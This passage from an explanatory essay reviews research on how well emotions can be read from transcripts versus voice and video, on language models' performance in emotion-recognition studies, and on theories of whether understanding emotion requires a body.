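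The moment after a decisive point is also an extreme case, and people don't always rely on the body over the face. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, people saw a scowling face on a body holding a dirty nappy. Children looked back and forth between the face and the body, but adults looked at the face and judged it without regard to the body. Perhaps people rely on the body mainly when the face is unclear, and a posed scowl is very clear.

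### Sound alone, picture alone, and both

Livingstone, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Common cues to emotion in the dynamic facial expressions of speech and song*, compared how well people judge emotion from sound, silent video or both. They recorded two trained singers speaking and singing sentences with emotionally neutral wording in a happy, sad or neutral way. Sixteen people then judged the emotion in the recordings.

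The scores are "unbiased hit rates". For happiness, this is the share of happy clips that a viewer called happy, multiplied by the share of the viewer's "happy" answers that were right. A viewer who called every clip happy would score 1 × ⅓ = 0.33 for happiness rather than 1.

| | Sound alone | Picture alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.80 | about 0.81 | about 0.84 |
| Song | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
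| Speech and song together | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.)

The face's apparent advantage in the combined results comes entirely from the singing. The singers had to use the same melody for every emotion, which took away much of their control over pitch and timing. In speech, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Livingstone and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because with only three answers to choose from, the voice alone was enough for most clips.

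The high scores also don't mean that strangers can read four out of five emotions from a voice. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* cites a much larger set of recordings, with 91 actors, six possible labels and 2,443 raters, who identified the intended emotion from sound alone only 40.9% of the time. That figure is ordinary accuracy, not an unbiased hit rate, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier scores, but the gap is large.

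The most useful result for a reader of transcripts may be that voice and face conveyed much of the same information. People could usually tell happy from sad with either the sound or the picture, but the words didn't help because all the sentences were neutral.

### Silence, lowered eyes and a polite smile

A speaker's face keeps moving after the voice stops. In another of their experiments, Livingstone and colleagues cut silent video of the same singers into three parts and showed them to 16 other viewers. The hit rate was 0.68 for the 1.9 seconds before the first word, 0.80 while the singer was speaking or singing, and 0.79 for the 1.9 seconds afterwards. Motion sensors on 12 vocalists had shown that their expressions could take up to 2.4 seconds to fade.

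The performers had prepared as if for an audience, and people in ordinary conversation may well show less. But a transcript has no words for those seconds, even though viewers could judge the emotion in them about as well as during the sentence.

A facial movement can be a complete reply. Barrett and colleagues mention that Samoans and other Polynesians may raise their eyebrows briefly to mean "yes". In a transcript, the question would appear unanswered. The same movement can be a greeting, a thank-you or the start of a flirtation, but adults in Japan consider it an impolite way to greet each other.

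Looking away is just as hard to interpret on its own. Keltner, Cowen and colleagues list lowered eyes as part of both pride and shame, but the head is up in pride and down in shame. A note that someone "looked down" would therefore fit either.

Faces and words can also contradict each other. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, a smiling adult gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present after they finished a task. The present was something like a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children smiled back and said thank you, but they often kept their eyes down and let their shoulders slump.

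Someone who read only the children's "thank you" for the present would think they were pleased, and so would someone who saw only a photograph of their mouths. Their eyes and shoulders showed that they were not. The children also made negative remarks about the present, so a full transcript would have contained a clue, though a more polite adult might not have made those remarks.

### What a face means often depends on the situation

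The children's smiles are much easier to understand once the viewer knows that the present was broken, and a sentence is enough to convey that. The earlier calculation shows how such context lets a viewer draw a much firmer conclusion from the same expression. A scowl raised the probability of anger from 10% to 33%. If the viewer knows that someone has just insulted the woman, and this alone makes anger 50% likely, the same scowl raises it to 81%. This assumes that she is as likely to scowl as before, both when she is angry and when she isn't.

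Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a scowling face as afraid when it came with a written description of danger. With other stories, the face looked determined or puzzled. People also rated photographs of professional actors differently when they could read the scenario the actor had been given.

A written account can thus include context that a close-up of a face lacks. Someone who reads that a woman's colleague took credit for her work may have a better idea of how she feels than someone who sees only her tight lips. But a reader can infer from the account only what people typically feel in that situation, and she may be an exception. She may have stopped caring about the job months ago, and her face or posture may be the only sign of it.

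### "She smiled bitterly"

When writers describe faces, they rarely describe just the movement. The adverb in "she smiled bitterly" is the writer's conclusion about her feelings, as it is in "she said bitterly". Barrett and colleagues distinguish identifying an action, such as smiling, from inferring a mental state. To keep the two separate, they write "scowl" instead of "angry expression".

In a 1983 study, researchers gave babies a biscuit and then took it away, and they described the babies' scowls as anger. Years later, one of those researchers, Joseph Campos, and his team concluded that such movements went with distress in general and were not a reliable sign of anger. Anyone with the video could look again and reach the new conclusion, which would have been impossible if the only record were the sentence "the baby was angry". Similarly, the Trobriand Islanders could disagree with Ekman's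 labels for his photographs of the Fore only because they had the pictures.

The writer's interpretation may still be more informative than the picture. A writer who was in the room saw the woman's whole body, heard what came before, and may have known her for years. The phrase can't contain more information about her feelings than the writer had, but it can easily contain more than a photograph or a transcript of her words. The reader has to trust the writer, who may have misread her. In a novel this risk mostly disappears, because a smile is bitter if a reliable narrator says so.

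Text could in principle record facial movement. A written list of FACS action units, with their intensity and timing, would let a reader judge the expression independently, but ordinary writing leaves most of this out. A reader can't tell from the word "smiled" whether the cheeks rose or how quickly the smile faded, and Livingstone and colleagues suggest that a smile that drops too fast may not look happy. Ekman objected to experiments that make people translate faces into words, arguing that much of the information in a face is hard to put into words.

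## Why can text models match people who watched the video?

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately language models and people judged the feelings of speakers describing emotional events in their own lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts and were at least as accurate as people who had watched the videos. If faces convey things that are hard to put into words, the people who watched should have had an advantage.

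This is some of the strongest evidence that a model given only text may not be at much of a disadvantage. It seems to conflict with the estimate that transcribing a single podcast sentence loses nearly half a bit of information about emotion, but both can be true because they concern different kinds of material, reference labels and readers.

### How Ickes's procedure works

Empathic accuracy is how closely a perceiver's inference matches what the other person reports having thought or felt. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known method of measuring it around 1990. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) used this method with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States.

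An interviewer filmed each man for about ten minutes while he answered questions about himself and his opinions. The man then watched the recording, pausing it whenever he remembered having a thought or feeling to note the moment and complete the sentence "I was thinking/feeling…". The researchers cut the recording into clips that ended at those moments. The perceivers, 326 White American undergraduates, watched the clips and wrote down what they believed the man was thinking or feeling.

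Judges then compare each guess with the man's own report. In Ickes's usual scheme, they give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. A perceiver's score is their total points divided by the maximum possible.

Inferring what someone is thinking is harder than naming their emotion. Hodges and Kezer give the example of a woman in a bar who feels good, perhaps because the working day is over or because the man beside her is flirting with her. Someone who writes only "she feels happy" has missed most of what was on her mind. Hodges and Kezer say that people infer strangers' thoughts better than chance but not very accurately, so a model can match human performance and still misunderstand a good deal.

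### What perceivers lose without the words, the voice or the picture

Researchers can use the same recordings to find out which cues people need. In a 1999 experiment by Gesn and Ickes, people who only heard the speakers did about as well as people who saw and heard them. Both groups did better than a third group, which watched the video with the sound filtered to make the words unintelligible.

Hearing someone's words also means hearing their tone, so this experiment couldn't separate the two. In 2007 Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast added a group that read a transcript. The table gives their results as Hodges and Kezer describe them.

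| What perceivers received | Words | Tone of voice | Face and body | Empathic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Sound alone | Yes | Yes | No | Similarly high |
| Transcript | Yes | No | No | Lower |
| Silent video | No | No | Yes | Lowest |

Removing the picture reduced perceivers' accuracy only slightly, while removing the words reduced it a great deal. Readers of the transcript scored between the other groups, which suggests that tone of voice helped the listeners. But Hodges and Kezer point out that reading an interaction also takes more mental effort than listening to it. Some of the readers' lower score may therefore come from that effort rather than from missing information, and the effort probably doesn't handicap a language model.

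Ickes's measure also favours words because it covers thoughts as well as feelings, and a person's posture doesn't show that she is worrying about the rent. Jamil Zaki and colleagues avoided this problem in 2009 by asking only about feelings. Speakers watched videos of themselves and continuously rated how good or bad they had felt. Perceivers rated the speakers' feelings in the same way, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings. Perceivers again did better with sound than with silent video, and the words were especially useful.

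Michael Kraus reported a more surprising result in 2017. Across five experiments, people who only heard others judged their emotions more accurately, on average, than people who could both see and hear them. The picture can't have removed information from the sound, so it must have distracted or misled the viewers. In one experiment, however, people heard a computer voice read the transcript, and they did worst of all. They had all the words, but not the way the speakers had said them. (A flat synthetic voice may also be distracting in its own right.)

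These experiments suggest that when people talk at some length, someone who hears them gains little from also seeing their faces, but someone who only reads their words is still at a disadvantage.

### Where the 7% figure comes from

In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, people who watched silent video did worse than people who read a transcript. The viewers should easily have done better if the popular claim were true that words carry only 7% of emotional meaning, while tone of voice carries 38% and the face 55%.

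The figures come from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967. In the first, with Morton Wiener, speakers said single words, some pleasant (such as "honey") and some unpleasant (such as "brute"), in a positive, neutral or negative tone. Listeners judged the speaker's attitude, and the tone affected their judgements far more than the word did. In the second, with Susan Ferris, people heard the word "maybe" in different tones while they looked at photographs of faces with different expressions. The face had about one and a half times as much influence as the voice.

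Mehrabian combined the two results into one formula:

*perceived liking = 0.07 × liking in the words + 0.38 × liking in the voice + 0.55 × liking in the face*.

Mehrabian never varied the words, the voice and the face in the same experiment. His formula also covers only liking and disliking, and he has warned that it doesn't apply to communication in general.

More importantly, the weights measure how much each cue influenced the judges, not how much it revealed about anyone's feelings. A cue can strongly influence people and still mislead them. The speakers were using a tone on request, so there was no real attitude for the judges to get right or wrong.

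Mehrabian's experiments used words like "maybe", which can't explain much. A sentence like "My sister stopped speaking to me after the funeral" would have conveyed far more, whatever the speaker's tone. The experiments are therefore consistent with the finding that short pieces of speech lose a lot in transcription, but they can't show how much a ten-minute story would lose.

### Three models against 127 people

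Oded and colleagues used longer and more natural material: recordings of people telling complex stories about emotional events in their own lives. The 127 human participants were students, some in the laboratory and some online. They either read the transcripts or watched the original videos, where they could also see the speakers' faces and bodies and hear their voices. The three models received only the transcripts, and their accuracy equalled or exceeded that of the people, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

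Oded and colleagues conclude that the words alone can support accurate judgements and that people may not make full use of them. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Reading Between the Lines*, they credited the models with "empathic accuracy". In the published version, they mostly keep that term for people and use "emotional-appraisal" for the models, which avoids suggesting that the models empathise.

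The result is impressive, especially since GPT-4 dates from 2023, but it doesn't show that nothing was lost in transcription. The viewers had more information, but the models may have been better at using what they had. Suppose a recording contains 1.5 bits of information about what the speaker felt and its transcript contains 1 bit. A viewer who picks up 40% of what is in the recording gets 0.6 bits. A model that picks up 70% of what is in the transcript gets 0.7 bits, which is more than the viewer gets, even though the transcript left out a third of the information.

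To measure how much a transcript loses, researchers have to keep the judge the same and change only the input. Hall and Schmid Mast tested people this way, and they did worse with transcripts than with sound. An equivalent test for models would give one system the transcript and then the recording, provided it handles both equally well.

A model trained on the writing of millions of people may also give ratings closer to the average of many viewers' ratings than a single viewer would. This advantage has little to do with insight into a particular speaker. Individual viewers make different mistakes, for example because they are tired or dislike the speaker. If ten viewers' mistakes are independent, averaging their ratings reduces the random part of the error to about a third. The model could therefore be more accurate than most individual viewers but less accurate than the average of ten.

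The scoring rule can also determine whether a model beats a viewer. Suppose a speaker rates her sadness, anger and fear at 5, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale. A viewer guesses 7, 5 and 3, and a model guesses 4, 2 and 2. If researchers average the errors, the model does better, because it is off by one point each time and the viewer by two. If they use correlation, the viewer does better, with a perfect 1.0 against 0.87, because correlation ignores the fact that all the viewer's guesses are two points too high.

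People do make this kind of mistake. Exame's *Você acha que o colega ficou bravo?* (2026) describes research in *Nature Communications* by Shir Genzer, Anat Perry and colleagues, with 2,866 participants in a preliminary survey and seven studies. (Genzer and Perry also worked on the transcript study.) Most of the studies found that observers rated other people's negative emotions as more intense than those people did. This happened when observers read accounts, watched videos and talked with strangers over video, so seeing and hearing the other person didn't remove the bias.

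A model without this bias could beat human viewers on sadness or anger without being any better at telling the two apart. But this probably doesn't explain all of Oded and colleagues' result, because observers exaggerated positive emotions less or not at all, and the models still did at least as well as people on those.

### What written tests of emotional intelligence leave out

Models have also done well on tests that psychologists designed for people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for each test, and 467 people took the old and new versions, which were about equally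 difficult. A model that had only memorised the published answers would have struggled to write the new questions.

In these tests, test-takers read about a situation and judge what someone probably feels or what they should do about it. In a made-up example, Maya has prepared for months for an exam, and an hour before it starts the university cancels it without explanation. Is she most likely to feel frustrated, guilty, proud or relieved? The sensible answer is "frustrated". But a friend standing next to Maya might see her grin with relief, because she had stopped revising weeks ago and expected to fail. The question is about how a typical person would feel, so a text model can answer it without seeing or hearing Maya.

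The test-writer has also already selected the details that matter. The item about Maya includes the months of preparation and the lack of explanation because they affect the answer, and it omits irrelevant details. In a real conversation, a listener has to work out which details matter. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a commentary by the 2025 study's researchers, acknowledges that the study used well-structured vignettes and that performance in messier real interactions remains unclear. The tests also came from Australia and Switzerland, so they provide little evidence about other cultures.

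Scores depend heavily on the test items, even when all of them are written. On the FACET questions that have a right answer, Lv and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average in both languages, with 57% in English and 64% in Chinese. Both scores are far below the 81% that older models averaged on the other five tests. Neither the FACET scores nor the 81% average measures how well language models understand emotion in general.

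Comparing the two languages also helps explain why models found hidden emotions so difficult. GPT-5 scored 28 percentage points lower on hidden emotions than on apparent ones in English, but only 9 points lower in Chinese. Missing voices and faces can't explain that difference, because the items are the same in both languages. Much of the English gap probably comes from how the models interpret the wording or the social setting, and they could in principle get better at that without any sound.

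### Ten minutes of talk contain many weak clues

The sarcasm and emotion estimates covered single sentences, whereas Oded and colleagues used whole stories. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter.

Suppose a speaker is either sad or content, and a reader can guess which from one sentence of the transcript with 60% accuracy, while a listener who also hears the voice is right 75% of the time. The reader gets only 0.03 bits of information per sentence, about as little as the transcripts provided in the sarcasm and emotion tasks. If the sentences are independent clues and each person chooses the emotion that most of them suggest, their accuracy grows with the number of sentences as follows.

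| Sentences | Reader | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 98% | almost 100% |

The listener's lead grows from 15 percentage points to 22, then shrinks to about 2 because both are nearly always right. A hundred sentences is roughly ten minutes of talk. A large loss per sentence can therefore leave almost no disadvantage over a long story.

People repeat themselves, so their sentences aren't independent, and a real reader would improve more slowly. Feelings also change during a story, so a reader can't work out how the speaker felt at one moment simply by adding up clues from the other nine minutes. Context should help most with a lasting mood, or with an event whose meaning the speaker has already explained.

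Longer accounts also help because they let a reader apply general knowledge. In an earlier study that Hodges and Kezer describe, people inferred the thoughts of new mothers. Those who relied more on stereotypes, for example that new mothers are short of sleep and love their babies, were more accurate, because the stereotypes were largely true of these women.

Hodges and Kezer expected stereotypes to lower accuracy for the Middle Eastern men, because they assumed Americans' stereotypes of them would be negative and wrong. But more stereotypical guesses again tended to be more accurate, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. People can evidently score well partly by knowing what someone in a given position is likely to think.

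Language models are trained on a lot of text about new mothers, funerals and failed exams. To test how well models can predict ratings from this general knowledge alone, researchers could give a model a one-line summary such as "a woman describes her father's death" and have it predict her ratings. The model would have to predict better from the full transcript to show that it had learned something about this particular woman.

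### Who supplies the answer changes which cues help

Empathic accuracy studies use the speaker's own report as the reference label. The speaker chooses what to tell and later rates how she felt, so the story and the label come from the same person and the same memory. If she thinks of her divorce mainly as a relief, she will probably describe and rate it that way. Anger that she hasn't noticed, or doesn't want to admit, may be missing from both the story and the label, and a friend who hears it in her voice would then be marked wrong.

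If annotators hear a line before deciding whether it is sarcastic, its tone has already influenced the label that a program must predict. A program that receives the sound has access to the same cue. Labels from people who heard the recording are therefore likely to favour listeners, while self-reports are likely to favour readers of text.

Genzer, Perry and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they took each speaker's own rating as correct. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish observers who exaggerate from speakers who play down what they feel. Some apparent overestimates may have been accurate readings of people who automatically said they were fine.

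This explanation could account for part of the difference between the sentence and story results, but measuring how much would require using both labels on the same recordings. If models given transcripts predicted the speakers' own ratings as well as viewers did, but were worse than viewers at predicting ratings given by close friends who had seen the video, the choice of label would explain a large part of the difference.

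### The speakers wanted to explain themselves

People who agree to tell an emotional story on camera generally want others to understand it, so they say what happened, why it mattered and often how they felt. A transcript that includes "I was devastated" already contains the speaker's own conclusion about how they felt.

Psychologists call a speaker's thoughts transparent when they correspond closely to what she is saying aloud. Hodges and Kezer note that perceivers generally infer transparent thoughts more accurately, and transparency depends on the speaker rather than on the perceiver's skill. An honest speaker can still be hard to read if she is wondering how her last remark came across, or planning dinner, while she talks.

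The nine men in Hodges and Kezer's study had some reason to be guarded, because a White American woman was asking them, among other things, how the role of women differed between American and Middle Eastern society. To see how much perceivers relied on the men's words, the researchers rated how closely each guess matched what the man was saying at that moment. Perceivers whose guesses were closer to his words were more accurate, so the words were useful even though the interview was somewhat awkward.

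Speakers' willingness to say what they feel seems to be one of the best explanations for the models' success, and it is easy to test. Researchers could group recorded moments by how openly the speakers say what they feel, then compare models with viewers on each group. If this explanation is right, the models should do well when speakers are open and lose their advantage when they aren't. The viewers' scores would probably fall too, because faces and voices are also ambiguous, so the gap between models and viewers might not be large.

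### Viewers don't use everything they see

Oded and colleagues suggest that people fail to make full use of the words, which fits several other findings. Kraus's viewers did worse with more information, and Genzer and Perry's observers overrated negative emotions even with the person in front of them. A viewer has to follow the story while watching the face and can't go back to a sentence she missed, whereas a model can use any part of the transcript when it answers.

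Motivation may also matter. According to the commentary on the emotional intelligence tests, what people can do differs from what they usually do. For example, they may avoid reading someone's emotions accurately when doing so is uncomfortable. Students in a study for course credit have little reason to try their hardest with the fifth stranger's story, but a model performs consistently throughout.

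People also have aims other than accuracy. In one of Genzer and Perry's studies, people who overestimated a stranger's negative emotions later showed that stranger more concern and empathy. Among couples, moderate overestimation was associated with a more satisfying relationship, and extreme errors in either direction with a less satisfying one. The researchers suggest that a false alarm does less harm than missing someone's distress. If so, the average viewer isn't trying to maximize accuracy, and a lower accuracy score than a model's doesn't mean she is worse at supporting a friend.

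People's shortcomings as judges can explain why a text model outperforms them with less information, but not why it does well in absolute terms. That depends on how much the words convey, so long context and speakers who are willing to say what they feel are more important explanations. The choice of label determines how much the model's score suffers from missing what the words leave out.

### Short messages, irony and masked distress

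A message saying only "ok, fine" gives a reader almost none of these advantages. There is no story to draw on, and the sender hasn't explained herself. Previous messages may help, especially if she usually writes "sure!" with a smiling face, but a model that sees only this message has to guess from what most people mean by it. Exame applies Genzer and Perry's findings to a manager's curt reply and suggests distrusting one's first interpretation, since people tend to see more anger than there is.

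Irony stays difficult for text models whenever the earlier conversation makes both the literal and the ironic reading plausible. Results like Oded and colleagues' may not reveal this weakness, because if only three sentences in a hundred-sentence story are ironic, a model could misread all three and still give nearly the right overall rating. Misreading three sentences would matter much more in a customer-service system if they were the caller's entire complaint.

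Masked distress is the most serious case. FACET contains a written example in which a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, asked whether she had forced a smile through the meal with something stuck in her chest. It could infer the hurt because she had mentioned the birthday. If she had written only "We had dinner at home for our anniversary", the model would have had no sign that she was hurt, but a friend at the table might have noticed that her smile was forced.

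Models can also err in the other direction. In FACET's questions about psychological crises, most models overestimated the danger when the signals conflicted. One user was frustrated by work stress but looking forward to a holiday, and several models still rated the risk as elevated because of isolated negative phrases. The reassuring detail was in the text, so the error came from misreading it rather than from lacking audio.

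When a message is ambiguous, a chatbot's best option is often to ask how the person is feeling instead of guessing. Asking works less well with a person who is hiding distress, because she may type "I'm fine" again. Someone in the room could notice that she was crying or took a long time to answer.

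## Does understanding an emotion require a body?

Someone sitting with a crying friend may feel their own throat tighten. Many theorists think bodily reactions like this are part of an emotion, and some think they also help people recognise what others feel. If so, a language model lacks something that adding sound and video wouldn't supply, because it would still have no body to react with.

The theories are easier to compare using a single example. A woman is driving at 60 miles an hour when a lorry pulls out of a side road. She brakes and stops a metre short of it. Her heart is pounding and her hands are shaking, and a minute later she is furious with the lorry driver. That evening she types out what happened to a chatbot.

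### James: fear is the feeling of a pounding heart

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist William James argued that seeing a danger directly causes bodily changes, and that the feeling of those changes is the fear. On his account, the driver sees the lorry and her heart pounds before she feels afraid, whereas the common-sense view is that her heart pounds because she is afraid.

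James's main argument is a thought experiment. He thought that if we imagine the driver's fear and then take away the pounding heart, shallow breathing and weak limbs, only a cold judgement about the lorry would remain. She might still think it best to brake, but she wouldn't be afraid.

On this account, a system without a body could know that the lorry was dangerous but couldn't fear it. However, James made this claim only about human beings, and did not rule out that "pure spirits" might have emotional lives. He also left quieter pleasures, such as solving a problem, out of his theory, as they seemed to need no bodily disturbance.

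James thought the best test would be someone with no bodily sensation at all. He knew of one good case, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who could feel nothing on or inside his body and could use only one eye and one ear. The boy's doctor reported that he showed shame when he soiled his bed, grief over a favourite dish he could no longer taste, and anger at the hospital attendants. James replied that the doctor had seen only the boy's behaviour and had never asked what he felt.

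Later researchers asked people with spinal cord injuries, who get less feedback from their bodies, about their emotions. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Gut Reactions* (2004), describes two studies with opposite results. In Hohmann's 1966 study, patients reported weaker emotions than before their injuries, except for sadness, and patients with injuries higher on the spine reported a greater effect. In 1988, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher found that such patients had intense emotions and rated their fear higher than the comparison groups did.

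Both groups' reports could be misleading. Therapists in the 1960s encouraged stoicism, so the earlier patients may have understated their emotions, and the later patients may not have remembered what their emotions felt like before their injuries. A spinal injury also leaves the face and hormones working, so even the later study doesn't show that people can feel emotion without any bodily feedback.

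### Damasio: the brain can act as if the body had changed

The neurologist Antonio Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposed that people learn to link kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied them. Suppose the driver returns to the junction a week later, this time on the side road, and considers pulling out in front of a car. Her stomach tightens, and the idea seems bad before she has thought about speeds and distances. Damasio calls this bodily signal a somatic marker.

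The signal can arise in two ways. In the "body loop", her stomach really tightens and nerves report the change to the brain. In the "as if body loop", the brain areas that represent the body adopt the same pattern without any change in the body. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. So on his theory, an emotion requires a brain that represents a body, even when the body doesn't change at the time.

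Damasio developed the idea to explain patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, language, memory and logic were normal, and they could still use their social knowledge in the laboratory. Yet they planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money. They also showed and felt less emotion than the situation called for, and Damasio suspected this led to their poor decisions.

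The evidence for his explanation is fairly narrow. Dunn and Lawrence point out that it comes largely from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which researchers measure how much players sweat before they make a choice.

A system without a body would have no somatic markers. Damasio calls these markers somatic because they relate to the state of a body. A program could learn a warning signal that steers it away from bad options, but that signal would not relate to the state of a body.

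### Lazarus and Scherer: fear depends on what the lorry means

The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that a person appraises what an event means for her along several dimensions, and that the results determine which emotion she has (Pineda, 2012). A "core relational theme" summarises the results for each emotion. The theme for fright is "facing an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger", and the theme for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine" (review of Prinz's *Gut Reactions*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

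These themes explain the driver's change of mood well. While the lorry is in front of her, the danger matters most. Once she has stopped, she decides the other driver must have seen her and pulled out anyway. She becomes angry, even though her heart is still pounding.

Klaus Scherer, whose work on voices and faces also starts from appraisals, describes them as a sequence of checks. The driver evaluates whether the event is relevant to her, what it will lead to, whether she can cope with it, and how it compares with her standards and those of others. But Scherer defines the emotion more broadly, as a coordinated change in several systems at once, including appraisal, bodily arousal, the urge to act, expression and feeling.

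Of all these theories, Lazarus's poses the fewest obstacles for a system without a body, because judging that a lorry is dangerous doesn't require a heart. However, his themes are about danger to oneself, and the lorry doesn't endanger the chatbot. The chatbot can work out what the near miss meant for the driver, but that is an appraisal on her behalf. Experiments on models' hidden states are needed to test whether they compute anything like these evaluations internally. On Scherer's definition, the chatbot would also lack the bodily arousal that has to change along with the appraisal.

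### Prinz: a bodily feeling that represents danger

Prinz agrees with James that the driver's fear is a perception of her own bodily changes, and with Lazarus that fear is an appraisal. He calls it an embodied appraisal because the perception of her pounding heart represents that she is in danger.

Prinz uses a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain how a feeling in the chest can represent danger. On this theory, a mental state represents something if that thing reliably causes the state and evolution or learning set the state up to detect it. Fire reliably causes smoke, but smoke doesn't represent fire because nobody set it up as a signal. A car's radar detector reliably beeps in response to police radar and was designed to do so. Its beep therefore represents police radar, even though no part of the beep means "police" or "radar".

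In the same way, the driver doesn't need to think "I am in danger" to be afraid. The lorry causes changes in her body, and she perceives them. Prinz argues that this perception evolved because it warned our ancestors of danger, since knowing only their heart rate would have been of little use. He compares it to recognising a dog by its fur and wagging tail, which are signs of a dog but not what makes it one.

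A system without a body could not have fear in this sense. But Prinz imagines creatures whose mental states track danger without tracking bodily changes, and he says these states would still help them survive. So his theory allows something without a body to represent danger, though he wouldn't call that state an emotion.

Barlassina and Newen (2014) object to this account in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion*. They argue that the driver is afraid of that particular lorry, and a perception of her body can't represent it. Prinz answers that a separate mental state, attached to her fear, represents the lorry. Barlassina and Newen think the fear itself combines that representation with the bodily perception. If they are right, a chatbot that represents the lorry has one of the two parts of fear but lacks the bodily perception.

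They also cite brain research on disgust, an emotion with obvious bodily effects such as nausea. The front part of the insula, a fold of the cortex, is involved in disgust, whereas signals about the state of the body arrive in the back part. They argue that if disgust were only a bodily perception, both would be processed in exactly the same place.

In a later paper, Pineda accepts that emotions are appraisals but denies that they are embodied ones, and he thinks he can explain James's observations without accepting James's conclusion. In *The double intentionality of emotional experience*, Cochrane argues that feeling one's bodily responses contributes significantly to emotional experience but isn't necessary for emotion.

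### Barrett: bodily sensations plus concepts

A minute after the near miss, the driver's hands are still shaking, but she now feels anger instead of fear. The physiologist Walter Cannon raised this sort of problem for James's theory in 1927 by arguing that fear, rage, fever and being cold affect the internal organs in similar ways. In 1962, Schachter and Singer injected people with adrenaline without telling them what to expect. The participants seemed angry if they were then given an insulting questionnaire, and happy if they shared a room with someone who was fooling around.

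Prinz replies that people given the same injection weren't necessarily in the same bodily state throughout the experiment. The insult may have changed people's bodies further, and the adrenaline may only have strengthened that reaction. Barrett's theory, by contrast, makes interpretation central.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review of facial expressions, thinks that the brain constructs emotions. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) explains that the brain does this by using concepts learned from experience and from other people to interpret sensations from the body and the outside world. One ingredient is core affect, which *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* (2021) defines as the mental representation of bodily changes, often felt as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or aroused. The driver's brain interprets her pounding heart as fear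 when the lorry is in front of her, and interprets much the same sensations as anger when she thinks about the other driver.

A language model trained on a lot of writing has probably learned plenty about the concepts. But it lacks the sensations and the task of keeping a living body supplied and in balance, which Barrett sees as the purpose of the whole system.

Not everyone puts this much emphasis on the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) contrasts Barrett's theory with that of Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions as states that are produced by rewards and punishments and give an animal goals to act on. On Rolls's theory, the main question about an artificial system would be whether it has anything like rewards, punishments and goals of its own, rather than whether it has a body.

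### From having emotions to recognising them

People who think that language models are limited by having no body can draw on these theories in an argument like this:

1. Having an emotion involves perceiving one's own body.
2. People recognise other people's emotions partly by re-enacting them.
3. A language model has no body with which to re-enact anything.
4. Therefore, its understanding of emotion is incomplete.

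The first premise is plausible but contested, since Lazarus, Pineda and Cochrane can all reject it. Even if it is true, it is only about having emotions. Together with the third premise, it implies that the chatbot doesn't feel fear as the driver did. The chatbot might still recognise her fear, as a doctor who has never had a migraine can diagnose one.

The third premise seems sound, although Damasio's "as if" loop complicates it a little. In this loop, the brain simulates bodily changes by reproducing patterns from the person's own past bodily states. Perhaps a language model could learn to simulate such changes from descriptions of pounding hearts, but it has no past bodily states to draw on.

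Only the second premise, then, connects the body with recognition. Suppose a friend is with the driver just after she stops. In one version of the re-enactment account, the friend sees the driver's wide eyes and tense mouth and copies them slightly without noticing. Feedback from the friend's own face then produces a trace of fear, which the friend attributes to the driver. In another version, the friend's brain simulates the expression without moving any muscles.

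If people recognise emotions only partly through re-enactment, a system that can't re-enact them may do just as well in another way. Showing that a language model must be worse at recognising emotions would require evidence that re-enactment is necessary, or at least that it provides something nothing else can.

### Can a smile make someone happier?

The first version depends on facial feedback, the idea that making a facial expression can produce or strengthen the matching emotion. James drew a similar conclusion from his own theory, and advised people who wanted to be more cheerful to smooth their brows and speak "in a major key".

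In a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and two colleagues, people rated cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. A third group held it in their non-dominant hand. Barlassina and Newen report that the teeth group found the cartoons funniest and the lips group found them least funny.

In 2016 Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues published *Registered Replication Report*, in which 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found almost no difference. Strack objected, among other things, that the laboratories had filmed the participants, which may have made them self-conscious.

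Supporters and critics then worked together on a larger test, reported in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022). Some participants copied a smile from a photograph, others followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and others used the pen.

| Experiment | Participants | How people smiled | Effect of smiling |
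|---|---|---|---|
| Strack and colleagues | 92 | Pen in teeth instead of lips | 0.82 points funnier, on a 0–9 scale |
| Wagenmakers and colleagues | 1,894 | Pen in teeth instead of lips | 0.03 points funnier, on the same scale |
| Coles and colleagues | 3,878 across all three tasks | Copying a photograph | 0.49 points happier, on a 1–7 scale |
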